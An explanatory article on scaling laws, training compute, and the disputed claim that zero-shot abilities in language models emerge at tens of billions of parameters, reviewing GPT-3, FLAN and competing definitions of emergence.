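# Zero-shot task ability as an emergent property of large language models with tens of billions of parameters, and its risks

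## How language models are trained, prompted and scaled

A large language model is a neural network that computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Developers train it only to make this prediction, using a very large body of text mostly from the web, but the trained model can also answer questions, translate or write code. Between about 2020 and 2022, researchers reported that models with tens of billions of parameters could do some tasks "zero-shot", from an instruction alone, while smaller models of the same design did little better than guess. Many called this ability emergent, although the meaning of that word is in dispute. The finding matters for safety because developers are unlikely to test a model before release for abilities they do not foresee. The figure of tens of billions does not carry over to today's models, which developers train on far more text per parameter.

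### Tokens, parameters and loss

The pieces of text are called tokens. A token may be a common word, a fragment of a rarer word or a punctuation mark, and every token comes from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens to split 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word.

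Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in *Speech and Language Processing* with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words, where "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. The model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine the probabilities. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion of them.

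Training sets the parameters by reducing an error measure, the cross-entropy loss. For a single token, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text goes on with "all", the loss at that point is −ln 0.44 = 0.82. Had it gone on with "that", the loss would have been −ln 0.08 = 2.53. A model that gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. The pretraining loss is the average over a long stretch of text:

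$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{all tokens before it})$$

If the token after "all" is "the" and the model gave it a probability of 0.77, the loss there is 0.26, and the average over the two tokens is 0.54. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens would have a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. With either measure, two models are properly comparable only if they share a vocabulary and are tested on the same text.

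After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the loss. People don't need to label the text, because it already contains the right answer at every position. This stage is called pretraining because developers usually follow it with more specialised training.

### Training compute

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations on the numbers in the network. A simple count gives a good estimate. To process one token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again, so four more. With *N* parameters and *D* training tokens, the total is

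$$C \approx 6ND$$

For GPT-3, which was trained on 300 billion tokens, that is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3, give 3.14 × 10²³ because the model's exact parameter count is slightly below 175 billion. The rule leaves out the network's attention operation, which they put at typically under 10% of the total for the models they analysed.

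Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all on the same 300 billion tokens, so a model with ten times the parameters also used ten times the compute. Comparing these models can show that the bigger ones do better, but not whether the extra parameters or the extra compute caused the improvement.

In newer models, more parameters do not always mean more training compute. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese model with 8.6 billion parameters, trained on about 12 trillion tokens. By the same rule, its training took some 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP, twice as much as GPT-3's, although it has a twentieth of the parameters. The report also describes a larger "mixture of experts" model, which sends each token through only part of the network, so that 3.8 billion of its 32.1 billion parameters are active for any one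 token. The rule counts only active parameters, so training the larger model took about 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half as much as the smaller one.

This is one reason to treat a bare parameter count with caution, and regulators have tended to look at compute instead. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its AI rules gives 10²³ FLOP of training compute as an indication, though not an absolute rule, that a model which generates language or certain other media is "general-purpose". The Commission associates that amount with one-billion-parameter models trained on large datasets; the 6*ND* rule implies about 17 trillion tokens for such a model. GPT-3 used about three times that amount of compute. According to the research institute Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok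 4, took around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 1,600 times GPT-3's total.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is an equation, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's loss to its size, its training data or its compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls as a power of each of these, provided the other two are not holding the model back. For size their law reads

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

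where *N* leaves out the parameters that merely encode the vocabulary and word positions, and *N_c* is a constant that depends on the tokenizer. The small exponent means slow progress. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), about 0.95, and even a tenfold increase takes off only about 16%. The exponent for data is 0.095, and for compute, if the developer spends it in the best way, 0.050.

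The result was influential because the trend was so regular. The models in the study ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and their losses lay close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. Brown and colleagues then extended the trend by two more orders of magnitude of compute with GPT-3 and saw only small deviations. A developer can therefore train a handful of small models, fit a line to their losses, and predict the loss of a larger model with fair accuracy before training it.

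One conclusion did not last. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with a growing budget to put most of it into bigger models: ten times the compute should buy a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to a technical choice. The earlier study had used one schedule for the size of the parameter adjustments whatever the length of the run, and this made short runs look worse than they needed to be. Their own equation has three terms:

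$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because language is not fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow, respectively. If either stays fixed, its term limits how far the loss can fall, so a very large model trained on too little data gets little benefit from much of its size.

By that standard the big models of 2020 to 2022 were badly short of data. The compute figures here follow from the 6*ND* rule:

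| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 8.6 billion | 12 trillion | 1,400 | 6.2 × 10²³ |

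Hoffmann and colleagues tested their prediction by training Chinchilla on the same compute budget as Gopher. Chinchilla beat the three larger models above it in the table on a wide range of tasks. Any parameter threshold that researchers measured on models like GPT-3 and Gopher therefore depends on a training ratio of one or two tokens per parameter, which developers soon abandoned.

### Giving a model a task

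There are three common ways to get a language model to do a particular task. Brown and colleagues contrast them using translation from English to French, and an example along their lines looks like this:

| Method | What the model receives | Do the parameters change? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | Translate English to French: cheese → | No |
| Few-shot prompt | Translate English to French: bread → pain; window → fenêtre; river → rivière; cheese → | No |
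| Fine-tuning | First, in training, thousands of pairs such as "bread → pain". Later, in use, only "cheese →" | Yes, throughout the extra training |

In all three cases the model continues the text, and the prompt is meant to make "fromage" the most probable continuation. Working out the task from the prompt alone, generally from the examples in it, is usually called in-context learning. Brown and colleagues typically put 10 to 100 examples into a few-shot prompt, as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could process at once. Fine-tuning usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples and a new round of training for each task.

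Zero-shot prompting is harder for the model than one-shot or few-shot prompting, partly because an instruction often leaves open what form the answer should take. Brown and colleagues point out that a person told to make a table of world records for the 200 metres might also wonder what to put in it. A poor zero-shot score can therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that it produced the wrong kind of answer.

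Instruction tuning fine-tunes a model on many tasks, each phrased as an instruction with a suitable response, so that the model gets better at following instructions, including new ones. Nearly every chatbot today has been instruction-tuned, but the version of GPT-3 that Brown and colleagues tested in 2020 had not, so "zero-shot" is a rather different test for a current model than it was then.

### From loss to task scores

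Researchers compare models on a task using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring method. One of the best known is MMLU, with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law and medicine. Each question has four options, so blind guessing gets about 25% right, which is called the chance level. The chance level is a third for questions with the options "True, False, or Neither", and practically zero when the model must write out an answer such as a number. Luck also has to be allowed for on small tests, because a guesser will quite often get 29 or 30 right on 100 four-option questions.

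A scaling law forecasts a model's loss, but the loss doesn't determine the benchmark score, because it is an average over all kinds of text and any one skill accounts for very little of it. Suppose one token in ten thousand is the answer to a sum, and a larger model gives these answers a probability of 0.9 where a smaller one gave them 0.01. The larger model is nearly always right where the smaller one was nearly always wrong, but this improvement lowers the average loss by only 0.00045, too little to notice on a graph. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) makes the same point about averages, and adds that while the overall loss can follow a smooth curve, individual tasks may improve, level off or get worse with scale.

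*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same mix of text have similar abilities when they have the same loss, even if they differ in size or design. But the curve that links loss to ability varies greatly from task to task, and the scaling law does not supply it. For some tasks, small models provide almost no useful data for fitting this curve. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that small and medium-sized models score close to random on benchmarks of school mathematics, trivia and programming.

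Researchers disagree about how often the link is regular enough to use. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) presents equations that predict accuracy on several popular benchmarks directly from the training budget. But Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). The pattern could also depend on the set-up. On a test of common-sense questions, performance followed a clean trend for one group's models but rose and fell for another's, and the two groups had differed in details such as the number of answer options.

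These results can both be right, since a law that works for several popular benchmarks may not work for a new task. On some of the 28 irregular tasks, scores fell as the loss improved, while on others they fluctuated or showed no trend. Lourie and colleagues label one group "breakthrough" tasks, where the improvement follows a curve, such as an S-shape, that is hard to extrapolate from its early part. Claims of emergent abilities are about curves of this kind.

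## What "zero-shot" and "emergent" mean

The terms "zero-shot" and "emergent" are older than large language models, and their meanings changed when researchers applied them to these models. Part of the dispute over emergent zero-shot abilities comes from people using different definitions.

### Two readings of "zero-shot"

In the usual sense today, a model does a task zero-shot when its prompt contains an instruction or a question but no worked examples, and its parameters stay fixed. Anyone can check this by reading the prompt. But people often take the word to mean something stronger, that the model had no training on the task either. A model can meet one of these conditions without the other:

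| | No training on the task | Training on the task |
|---|---|---|
| No examples in the prompt | A model trained only to predict web text gets the written rules of a game invented yesterday | A chatbot fine-tuned on thousands of summaries gets the instruction "summarise this article" |
| Examples in the prompt | The same model also gets a few sample moves | The same chatbot also gets three articles with their summaries |

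Only the top left cell is zero-shot on both readings. Much everyday use of chatbots probably belongs in the top right.

Brown and colleagues addressed a related ambiguity when they presented GPT-3. Some people had used "zero-shot transfer" for any use of a language model that did not change its parameters, even if the prompt contained many examples. Brown and colleagues used "zero-shot" only for prompts with no examples, and deliberately left open whether a model learns a task when prompted or recognises one from its training. They thought the answer probably varies by task. Unscrambling the letters of a word is likely to be new to the model, while the ability to translate must come from pretraining. A zero-shot score for GPT-3 therefore shows what the model can do without examples, but not where the ability came from.

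### The older meaning in computer vision

The term dates from 2009, when Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues, in *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes*, studied programs that must recognise classes missing from their training examples. Suppose a program has learned to label pictures of animals but has never had a picture of a dog. It can still name one if it can detect general properties and has a list of which animals have which properties. Their illustration uses five yes-or-no properties: having fur, having a tail, breathing underwater, eating meat and moving slowly. A dog is then (1, 1, 0, 1, 0). The program works in two steps,

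$$H(x) = L(S(x))$$

where *S* turns the input *x* into a list of predicted properties, and *L* picks the class whose known properties are closest to that list. No dog pictures are necessary, because the program can learn what "furry" looks like from cats and bears.

Their experiment used brain scans instead of pictures. Nine people thought about 60 concrete words, such as "bear" and "truck", while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The researchers trained the program on the scans for 58 of the words, then had it match the scans for the other two to their words. They repeated this for all 1,770 possible pairs. When the program used 218 properties that online workers had rated for each word, it was right 80.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

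"Unseen" has an exact meaning here, since the experimenters removed the scans for two words. Only the classes are new, because the program was trained to match scans to words, whereas with language models the whole task is supposed to be new. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced the image model CLIP, falls between the two uses. It tested the model on unseen datasets as a stand-in for unseen tasks, which it acknowledges is imperfect. A dataset of house numbers from street photographs corresponds to the real task of transcribing numbers, but it is unclear what real task corresponds to CIFAR-10, a popular set of small pictures. A good zero-shot score on CIFAR-10 mostly shows that a model can handle an unfamiliar kind of picture.

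In practice, experiments did not always meet even the exact definition. Vision researchers often used a network already pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, objected that if ImageNet contains the test classes, the system has already seen them. They designed new tests without the overlap, and *A Generative Model For Zero Shot Learning Using Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (2017) confirms that scores dropped significantly on them. This problem is harder to fix for language models, because their pretraining data is a large part of the web and has no list of classes to check.

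### How new is an unseen task?

Researchers have used two standards for what counts as "unseen" by a language model. The looser standard holds out only a dataset, so a model may train on three collections of film reviews labelled positive or negative and then be tested on a fourth. The stricter standard holds out the whole task type, so the model cannot have had any training in judging whether a text is positive or negative.

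Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, used the stricter standard for FLAN, an instruction-tuned model. They grouped 62 datasets into 12 clusters by task type. To test each cluster, they fine-tuned a separate version of the model without it. For natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another, they also left out paraphrasing because the two are so similar.

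Task types have no obvious boundaries. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) followed a similar plan with a model called T0. They left sentence completion out of its training because it might be too close to inference. FLAN's training for the inference test included common-sense datasets, some of which consist of finishing a sentence or paragraph. By the T0 group's standard, FLAN had practised something close to the task. Webson and colleagues concede that such categories are fuzzy, since datasets that test "common sense" range from school science to US cultural norms. They grouped datasets more by format than by skill.

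A larger problem is that these standards mainly govern instruction tuning, which comes after pretraining. Webson and colleagues point out that many websites list trivia questions with their answers. Learning to predict the text of these pages trains a model to answer questions, with the correct answers supplied. The researchers suspect that such material accounts for much of the zero-shot ability of language models.

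GPT-3 scored 64.3% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with no examples in the prompt, so the result is zero-shot on the usual reading. As far as anyone knows, it also meets the held-out dataset standard, since Brown and colleagues looked for test material in the training text and found no evidence that it had affected this score. But it fails the held-out task standard if the training text included trivia pages, which is very likely. Some results fail even the held-out dataset standard. In the Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to, 132 test items appeared in GPT-3's training text, though in a different format. The score was only 2.6% lower on the items that did not overlap.

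Translation is harder to classify. Wei, Bosma and colleagues tested it as an unseen task type, but "unseen" here only means that instruction tuning contained no translation. About 10% of the model's pretraining data was not in English. The corpus had 2.49 trillion tokens, so the non-English part came to about 250 billion, not far short of the 300 billion on which GPT-3 trained in total. Nobody included that text to teach translation, and a page of French does not show what its sentences mean in English. However, web text often mixes languages on one page or in one sentence, so some of it very likely gave a phrase next to its translation.

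GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, is a cleaner example. Its developers filtered other languages out of its training data and missed only about 10 megabytes of French, yet according to Brown and colleagues it could translate between French and English to some extent. But 10 megabytes is more than a million words. Models can have more or less training on a task, and for a model trained on the web it is very hard to establish how much it had. This is a good reason to define zero-shot by what is in the prompt and treat the origin of the ability as a separate question.

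### From "More Is Different" to language models

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) traces the word "emergent" to G. H. Lewes in 1877, but its use in AI owes more to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". Anderson argued that nobody can understand large collections of particles through "a simple extrapolation of the properties of a few particles". New properties appear at each level of complexity, so chemistry and biology each need their own laws, even if physicists know everything about the particles.

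The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt took up the idea in a blog post on machine learning, defining emergence as "qualitative changes that arise from quantitative increases in scale" (quoted by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University). *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) adapted this definition and narrowed it to abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. The paper has more than 5,500 citations, according to the review *Emergence* (2025), and its definition is still in use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives much the same one, but warns that researchers dispute whether the abilities appear suddenly.

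Wei and colleagues use the idea very differently from Anderson. Anderson was concerned with extrapolating from a few parts to a whole made of very many, where new laws appear. Wei and colleagues are concerned with extrapolating along a graph from small models to large ones, which begin to score above chance. Opinions differ on how much this difference matters. *Emergence* credits Wei and colleagues with making the comparison to a physical phase transition "concrete and rigorous". Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, complain that almost all writing on language models has lost Anderson's basic argument.

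### The three parts of the threshold definition

Taken literally, the one-sentence definition requires only that small models lack the ability. CSET observes that Wei and colleagues clearly also have in mind abilities that appear suddenly and unpredictably. These are separate conditions, as some invented scores on a test with four answer options show:

| Parameters | 1 billion | 3 billion | 10 billion | 30 billion | 100 billion |
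|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 25% | 25% | 26% | 25% | 68% |
| Task B | 25% | 34% | 43% | 52% | 61% |
| Task C | 25.5% | 26.5% | 29.5% | 38.5% | 65.5% |

Task A meets all three conditions. Task B fits the one-sentence definition, since the smallest model is at chance and the largest is far above it. But the improvement on task B is gradual and easy to extrapolate. CSET compares this kind of improvement to that of professional basketball players, who can do things they couldn't do at age five because many small improvements added up. Wei and colleagues don't count such cases as emergent, because they look for scores that stay near chance up to some critical model size.

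The score on Task C rises steeply at the end, but the rise is predictable because the margin over chance triples at each step, from 0.5 points to 1.5, 4.5, 13.5 and 40.5. A researcher would need a very large test to notice this pattern early. With 1,000 questions, the score from random guessing typically varies by about 1.4 points in either direction, which is enough to hide the first two margins. Whether an ability looks predictable may therefore depend on the length of the test.

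Whether people can tell that an ability is emergent also depends on which models exist. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) criticises the definition for describing only the shape of a curve and not what happens inside the model. If developers had only ever used sufficiently large models, nobody would know how small ones perform or which abilities were emergent, even though the large models would be exactly the same. Wei and colleagues accept a milder version of this point. They do not regard the size at which an ability appears as fixed, and they expect that better training data could lower it.

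Sharpness has a similar weakness, because it depends on how far apart the tested models are in size. The two largest models in the GPT-3 series have 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, with nothing in between, so a fairly gradual rise over that range would look like a jump. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell also doubt the comparison with phase transitions such as the freezing of water. A change in one simple quantity, temperature, makes water freeze, whereas the "scale" of a language model combines billions of interdependent parameters with a huge body of human writing.

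Wei and colleagues infer unpredictability from the absence of the ability in small models. This works for task A, because extrapolating a flat line gives another flat line. But it shows only that one cannot predict the jump "simply by extrapolating" the same score. Some other measurement of the small models might reveal progress that the score misses, and much of the dispute over scoring is about whether such measurements exist.

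### Emergence as a by-product of training

Many people use "emergent" for any ability that a model acquires, gradually or suddenly, without its being an explicit aim of training. Some of the earliest observations fit this sense well. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* credits Liu and colleagues with the first, in 2018, when they found that a model trained to write Wikipedia articles had also learned to transliterate names between languages, an "unexpected side-effect". *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the 2019 paper that introduced GPT-2, reports a similar result for reading comprehension. GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short texts. It matched or beat three of four earlier systems without using the dataset's 127,000 training examples.

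The main objection is that the by-product sense covers too much. CSET points out that in deep learning every ability is emergent in this way, since programmers specify how a network learns and not what it ends up doing. The word then distinguishes neural networks from conventional software, but not one ability of a network from another. The meaning of "explicit aim" is also unclear, because the aim of pretraining is to predict every token, including the answers on a trivia page. Krakauer and colleagues argue that the more information about the world language already contains, the less reason there is to call an ability emergent when a model has learned it from text, since training may have "programmed" the ability into the network.

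The by-product sense is broad, but it is useful for safety because it covers abilities that a developer did not set out to create and so may not think to test, including those that grew gradually.

Even Wei and colleagues mix the two senses at one point. In their discussion, they also call the few-shot abilities unpredictable because pretraining does not explicitly include the tasks. This would be just as true of an ability that improved in a straight line.

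### Emergence at a level of loss

Another definition sets the threshold by pretraining loss instead of model size. By this definition, an ability is emergent if models with loss above the threshold lack it and models with loss below the threshold have it, whatever their size.

The best argument for defining emergence by loss is that parameter thresholds can differ widely between model families. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Wei and colleagues list abilities as appearing at 280 billion parameters in Gopher but at 70 billion in Chinchilla, which was trained on far more text with a similar amount of compute. A definition by loss can treat these as the same threshold. Wei and colleagues tried something close to this by plotting scores against perplexity on Wikipedia text. They found that perplexity tracked compute closely for these two families, but warned that this might not last.

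The loss-based definition can only compare models that share a vocabulary, and Berti and colleagues report that the link between loss and ability can break down completely when test material differs from the training data. The definition also isn't enough to predict an ability, because someone must first find the relevant loss threshold, most simply by examining a model that has already passed it. How well real abilities follow such a threshold is an empirical question that belongs with the dispute over scoring.

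### Emergence as a new internal organisation

Krakauer and colleagues set a stricter condition, taken from the study of complex systems. In their account, an emergent property must allow a new and simpler description of a system that still predicts how it behaves, but the property need not appear suddenly. For example, engineers who study flowing water can work with a few large-scale quantities, such as pressure and total mass, and ignore most of the detail about individual molecules.

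They list five conditions and expect at least some of them to hold:

- Adding more components produces a new organisation that has a simpler description.
- A rapid change, such as a phase transition, produces one.
- The system makes use of compressed internal representations.
- It finds a small "alphabet" of building blocks from which it can encode regularities.
- It can use what it learned on one task to solve different ones.

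Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of system. In physics and chemistry, complex behaviour comes from many simple and nearly identical parts. Brains, economies and language models instead take in a great deal of structure from a complex environment, and training adjusts every parameter individually. A good test score could simply reflect that structure, so they think behaviour alone cannot establish emergence in a language model and researchers have to look inside the network. They add that an internal program that works only once its last piece is in place would produce a sudden jump in scores without emergence in their sense.

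Their possible example is OthelloGPT, a small model trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board without any increase in the model's size. But Krakauer and colleagues are cautious about this example because another study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and there was only weak evidence that the model used it to choose moves.

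This definition is closer to Anderson's than the others are, and it raises a better scientific question than whether a curve bends. Berti and colleagues turn it into a test by asking whether a simple mechanism tracks the ability, whether altering that mechanism changes the behaviour, and whether knowing the mechanism makes the individual parameters irrelevant. The definition is hard to apply for now, and they note that most of the 137 abilities catalogued by Wei and colleagues remain untested in this way. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs a different definition, because an ability can be both dangerous and unforeseen whatever mechanism produces it.

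### One ability, different answers

The definitions disagree about actual abilities, not only invented ones:

| Ability | Threshold sense | By-product sense | New internal organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's average zero-shot score on 42 benchmarks | No, it rises steadily with size | Yes | Not shown |
| PaLM judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | Yes, smaller models are at chance | Yes | Not shown |
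| LaMDA adding eight-digit numbers with written-out steps | Yes, the steps help only from 40 million parameters | No, fine-tuning taught the method | Not shown |
| OthelloGPT representing the board | No, nobody varied the size | Yes | Possibly |

GPT-3's average score matters most here because it is the broadest zero-shot result from the period. Brown and colleagues found that it "improves steadily" as the models get bigger, so it fits the by-product sense but not the threshold sense. The average could still climb smoothly if each of the 42 scores jumped at a different size, and Brown and colleagues warn against treating it as a rigorous benchmark. But their scores for trivia questions and translation also improve smoothly with size, with or without examples in the prompt.

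LaMDA, a Google language model, is the opposite case. Its developers fine-tuned it specifically to write out the intermediate steps of a sum, yet writing them out helped only above 40 million parameters. That is about a thousandth of the size usually associated with emergence, so the threshold definition does not require tens of billions of parameters.

Most of the evidence for size thresholds is also not zero-shot. The eight tasks that Wei and colleagues plot as their main cases all had worked examples in the prompt. Only two of the 23 entries in their summary list are expressly about doing tasks without examples. One, at 68 billion parameters, is following instructions after instruction tuning. The other, at 175 billion, is zero-shot chain of thought, in which the model reasons step by step without seeing a sample solution. It is therefore a mistake to cite their paper as evidence that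 dozens of zero-shot abilities appear at a certain size.

### Confusion in public debate

CSET documents that journalists and politicians have conflated these meanings. A voiceover on the American television programme *60 Minutes* said that some AI systems "are teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have". This resembles the by-product sense, but no scientific definition of emergence includes models teaching themselves. Berti and colleagues describe another loose usage in the media, in which "emergent abilities" means in-context learning.

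The Science Committee of the US House of Representatives made the opposite mistake. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the sudden jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers, and the committee wrote that this had left the paper by Wei and colleagues "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". Schaeffer and colleagues were disputing that abilities appear sharply and unpredictably. They did not deny that large models can do things that small ones cannot, or that models acquire abilities nobody trained them for.

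## The evidence for a threshold at tens of billions of parameters

Two sets of experiments did most to spread the idea that zero-shot ability needs tens of billions of parameters. OpenAI tested GPT-3 at eight sizes in 2020, and Google tested the effect of instruction tuning on models of five sizes in 2021. In both, some abilities appeared only in the largest models. Neither set shows that zero-shot ability in general appears at a certain size, and researchers soon got similar results from much smaller models.

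### GPT-3 at eight sizes

The broadest result is GPT-3's average score on 42 benchmarks. Brown and colleagues plotted this average without printing its values, but they list the score of every model on every task, which is enough to approximate it. The figures here average 41 accuracy scores and one exact-match score, in per cent:

| Parameters | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
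| 125 million | 23.2 | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 29.2 | 31.9 | 33.6 |
| 13 billion | 34.3 | 40.6 | 43.6 |
| 175 billion | 42.7 | 51.1 | 57.4 |

Each model has roughly ten times the parameters of the one before. The zero-shot average rises by 6.0, 5.1 and 8.4 points, but ten small arithmetic tests account for nearly two thirds of the last rise. Without them, the average goes from 30 to 38, 44 and 48, so each increase in size adds less than the one before. Most of what GPT-3 could do without examples improved gradually, with arithmetic as the exception.

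The zero-shot scores on four tasks, given here for five of the eight sizes, show how different the curves can be:

| Task | 125M | 1.3B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 4.2 | 19.7 | 38.7 | 41.8 | 64.3 |
| Two-digit addition | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 15.4 | 76.9 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 1.35 | 48.3 |
| Language inference (ANLI, round 3) | 33.6 | 33.4 | 34.8 | 34.4 | 34.5 |

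Trivia scores show no threshold. On ANLI, a deliberately difficult inference test, every model scored about a third, the score expected from guessing. In the GPT-3 data, subtraction comes closest to a zero-shot ability that appears with size. On a test of 2,000 subtraction problems, the 13-billion-parameter model got 27 right and the largest model got 966.

Memorised answers cannot explain much of this arithmetic ability. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their three-digit problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The model's mistakes, such as failing to carry a 1, also look like calculation errors.

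The threshold's location is much less clear because the two largest models differ so much in size. A jump at 20 billion parameters would fit the data as well as one at 150 billion, so "tens of billions" is a guess.

The threshold also depends on the prompt. The 13-billion-parameter model got 15.4% of two-digit addition questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?" right with no example in the prompt, and 73.0% with one solved example. It could already add two-digit numbers fairly well, but it seldom did so when given only the question. For three-digit addition, one example raised its score from 1.4% to only 15.4%, so the model probably lacked most of that skill.

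On some tasks, even the largest model did poorly without examples. In one test, the model must recover a word after random symbols have been inserted between its letters, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". GPT-3 solved 8.3% of these zero-shot, 45.4% with one example and 67.2% with a hundred. The more striking effect of size in 2020 was on how much the models gained from examples. The gap between average zero-shot and few-shot scores widened from 2 points in the smallest model to almost 15 in the largest.

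### The FLAN experiment

Instruction tuning gave a more direct test of zero-shot ability, because it aims to get a model to do new tasks from instructions alone. In the FLAN study, Wei and colleagues started from LaMDA-PT, a Google language model that had only been pretrained. They wrote ten instruction templates for each of 62 datasets. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, so a dataset for judging film reviews might also supply the instruction to write one. The tuning ran for only 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, about 246 million tokens in all, which is a ten-thousandth of the size of the pretraining corpus.

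To study the effect of size, the researchers tuned models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 40 tasks of seven types, then tested them on three other types: language inference, common-sense reasoning, and "closed-book" questions, which a model must answer from memory.

Tuning substantially improved the two largest models on the held-out tasks but made the other three worse. A developer who had tried the method only on models of up to 8 billion parameters would have concluded that it hurt performance and might well have dropped it.

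Wei and colleagues suggest that the cause is limited capacity. In a small model, learning about 40 tasks may use up all the capacity and displace more general abilities from pretraining. In a large model, the same tasks take up only part of the capacity, and the model also learns to follow instructions in general, which it can apply to new tasks. This would explain the change of sign, but they offer it only as a possibility and did not measure capacity. Later results with other models make it doubtful that 8 billion parameters are too few.

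A separate experiment tested whether the instructions mattered or whether tuning on many tasks was enough. One version of the model was tuned only on inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation. Another also had a bare label, such as "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]", before each input. Both did substantially worse than FLAN on four held-out task types. The version without labels was at a disadvantage because it was tested with instructions but had not been tuned on any. But the version with labels did worse even when the test used labels too, so an unfamiliar test format cannot be the whole explanation. Performance on the held-out tasks also generally rose as the researchers added more types of task to the training, and it had not levelled off at seven.

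The 137-billion-parameter FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and on 10 of them it also beat GPT-3 with examples. These counts slightly overstate its zero-shot ability, because Wei and colleagues used the template that scored best on a separate set of labelled questions, which requires examples of the task even though none appears in the prompt. Tuning improved on the untuned model in only three of seven tasks that consist of finishing a sentence or paragraph, presumably because a language model can continue a text without instructions.

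FLAN found a threshold for benefiting from instruction tuning, somewhere between 8 and 68 billion parameters. The untuned 8-billion-parameter model almost certainly had some ability at the held-out tasks already, because tuning made it worse at them.

### Thresholds for particular tasks

In their 2022 survey of emergent abilities, Wei and colleagues collected thresholds from several model families. Four of them show how far apart the figures are:

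| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Zero-shot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | No, few-shot |
| Arithmetic benchmark with three-digit sums and two-digit products | LaMDA | 68 billion | 10²³ | No, two examples |
| Following instructions after tuning | FLAN | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ | Yes |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | No, one example |

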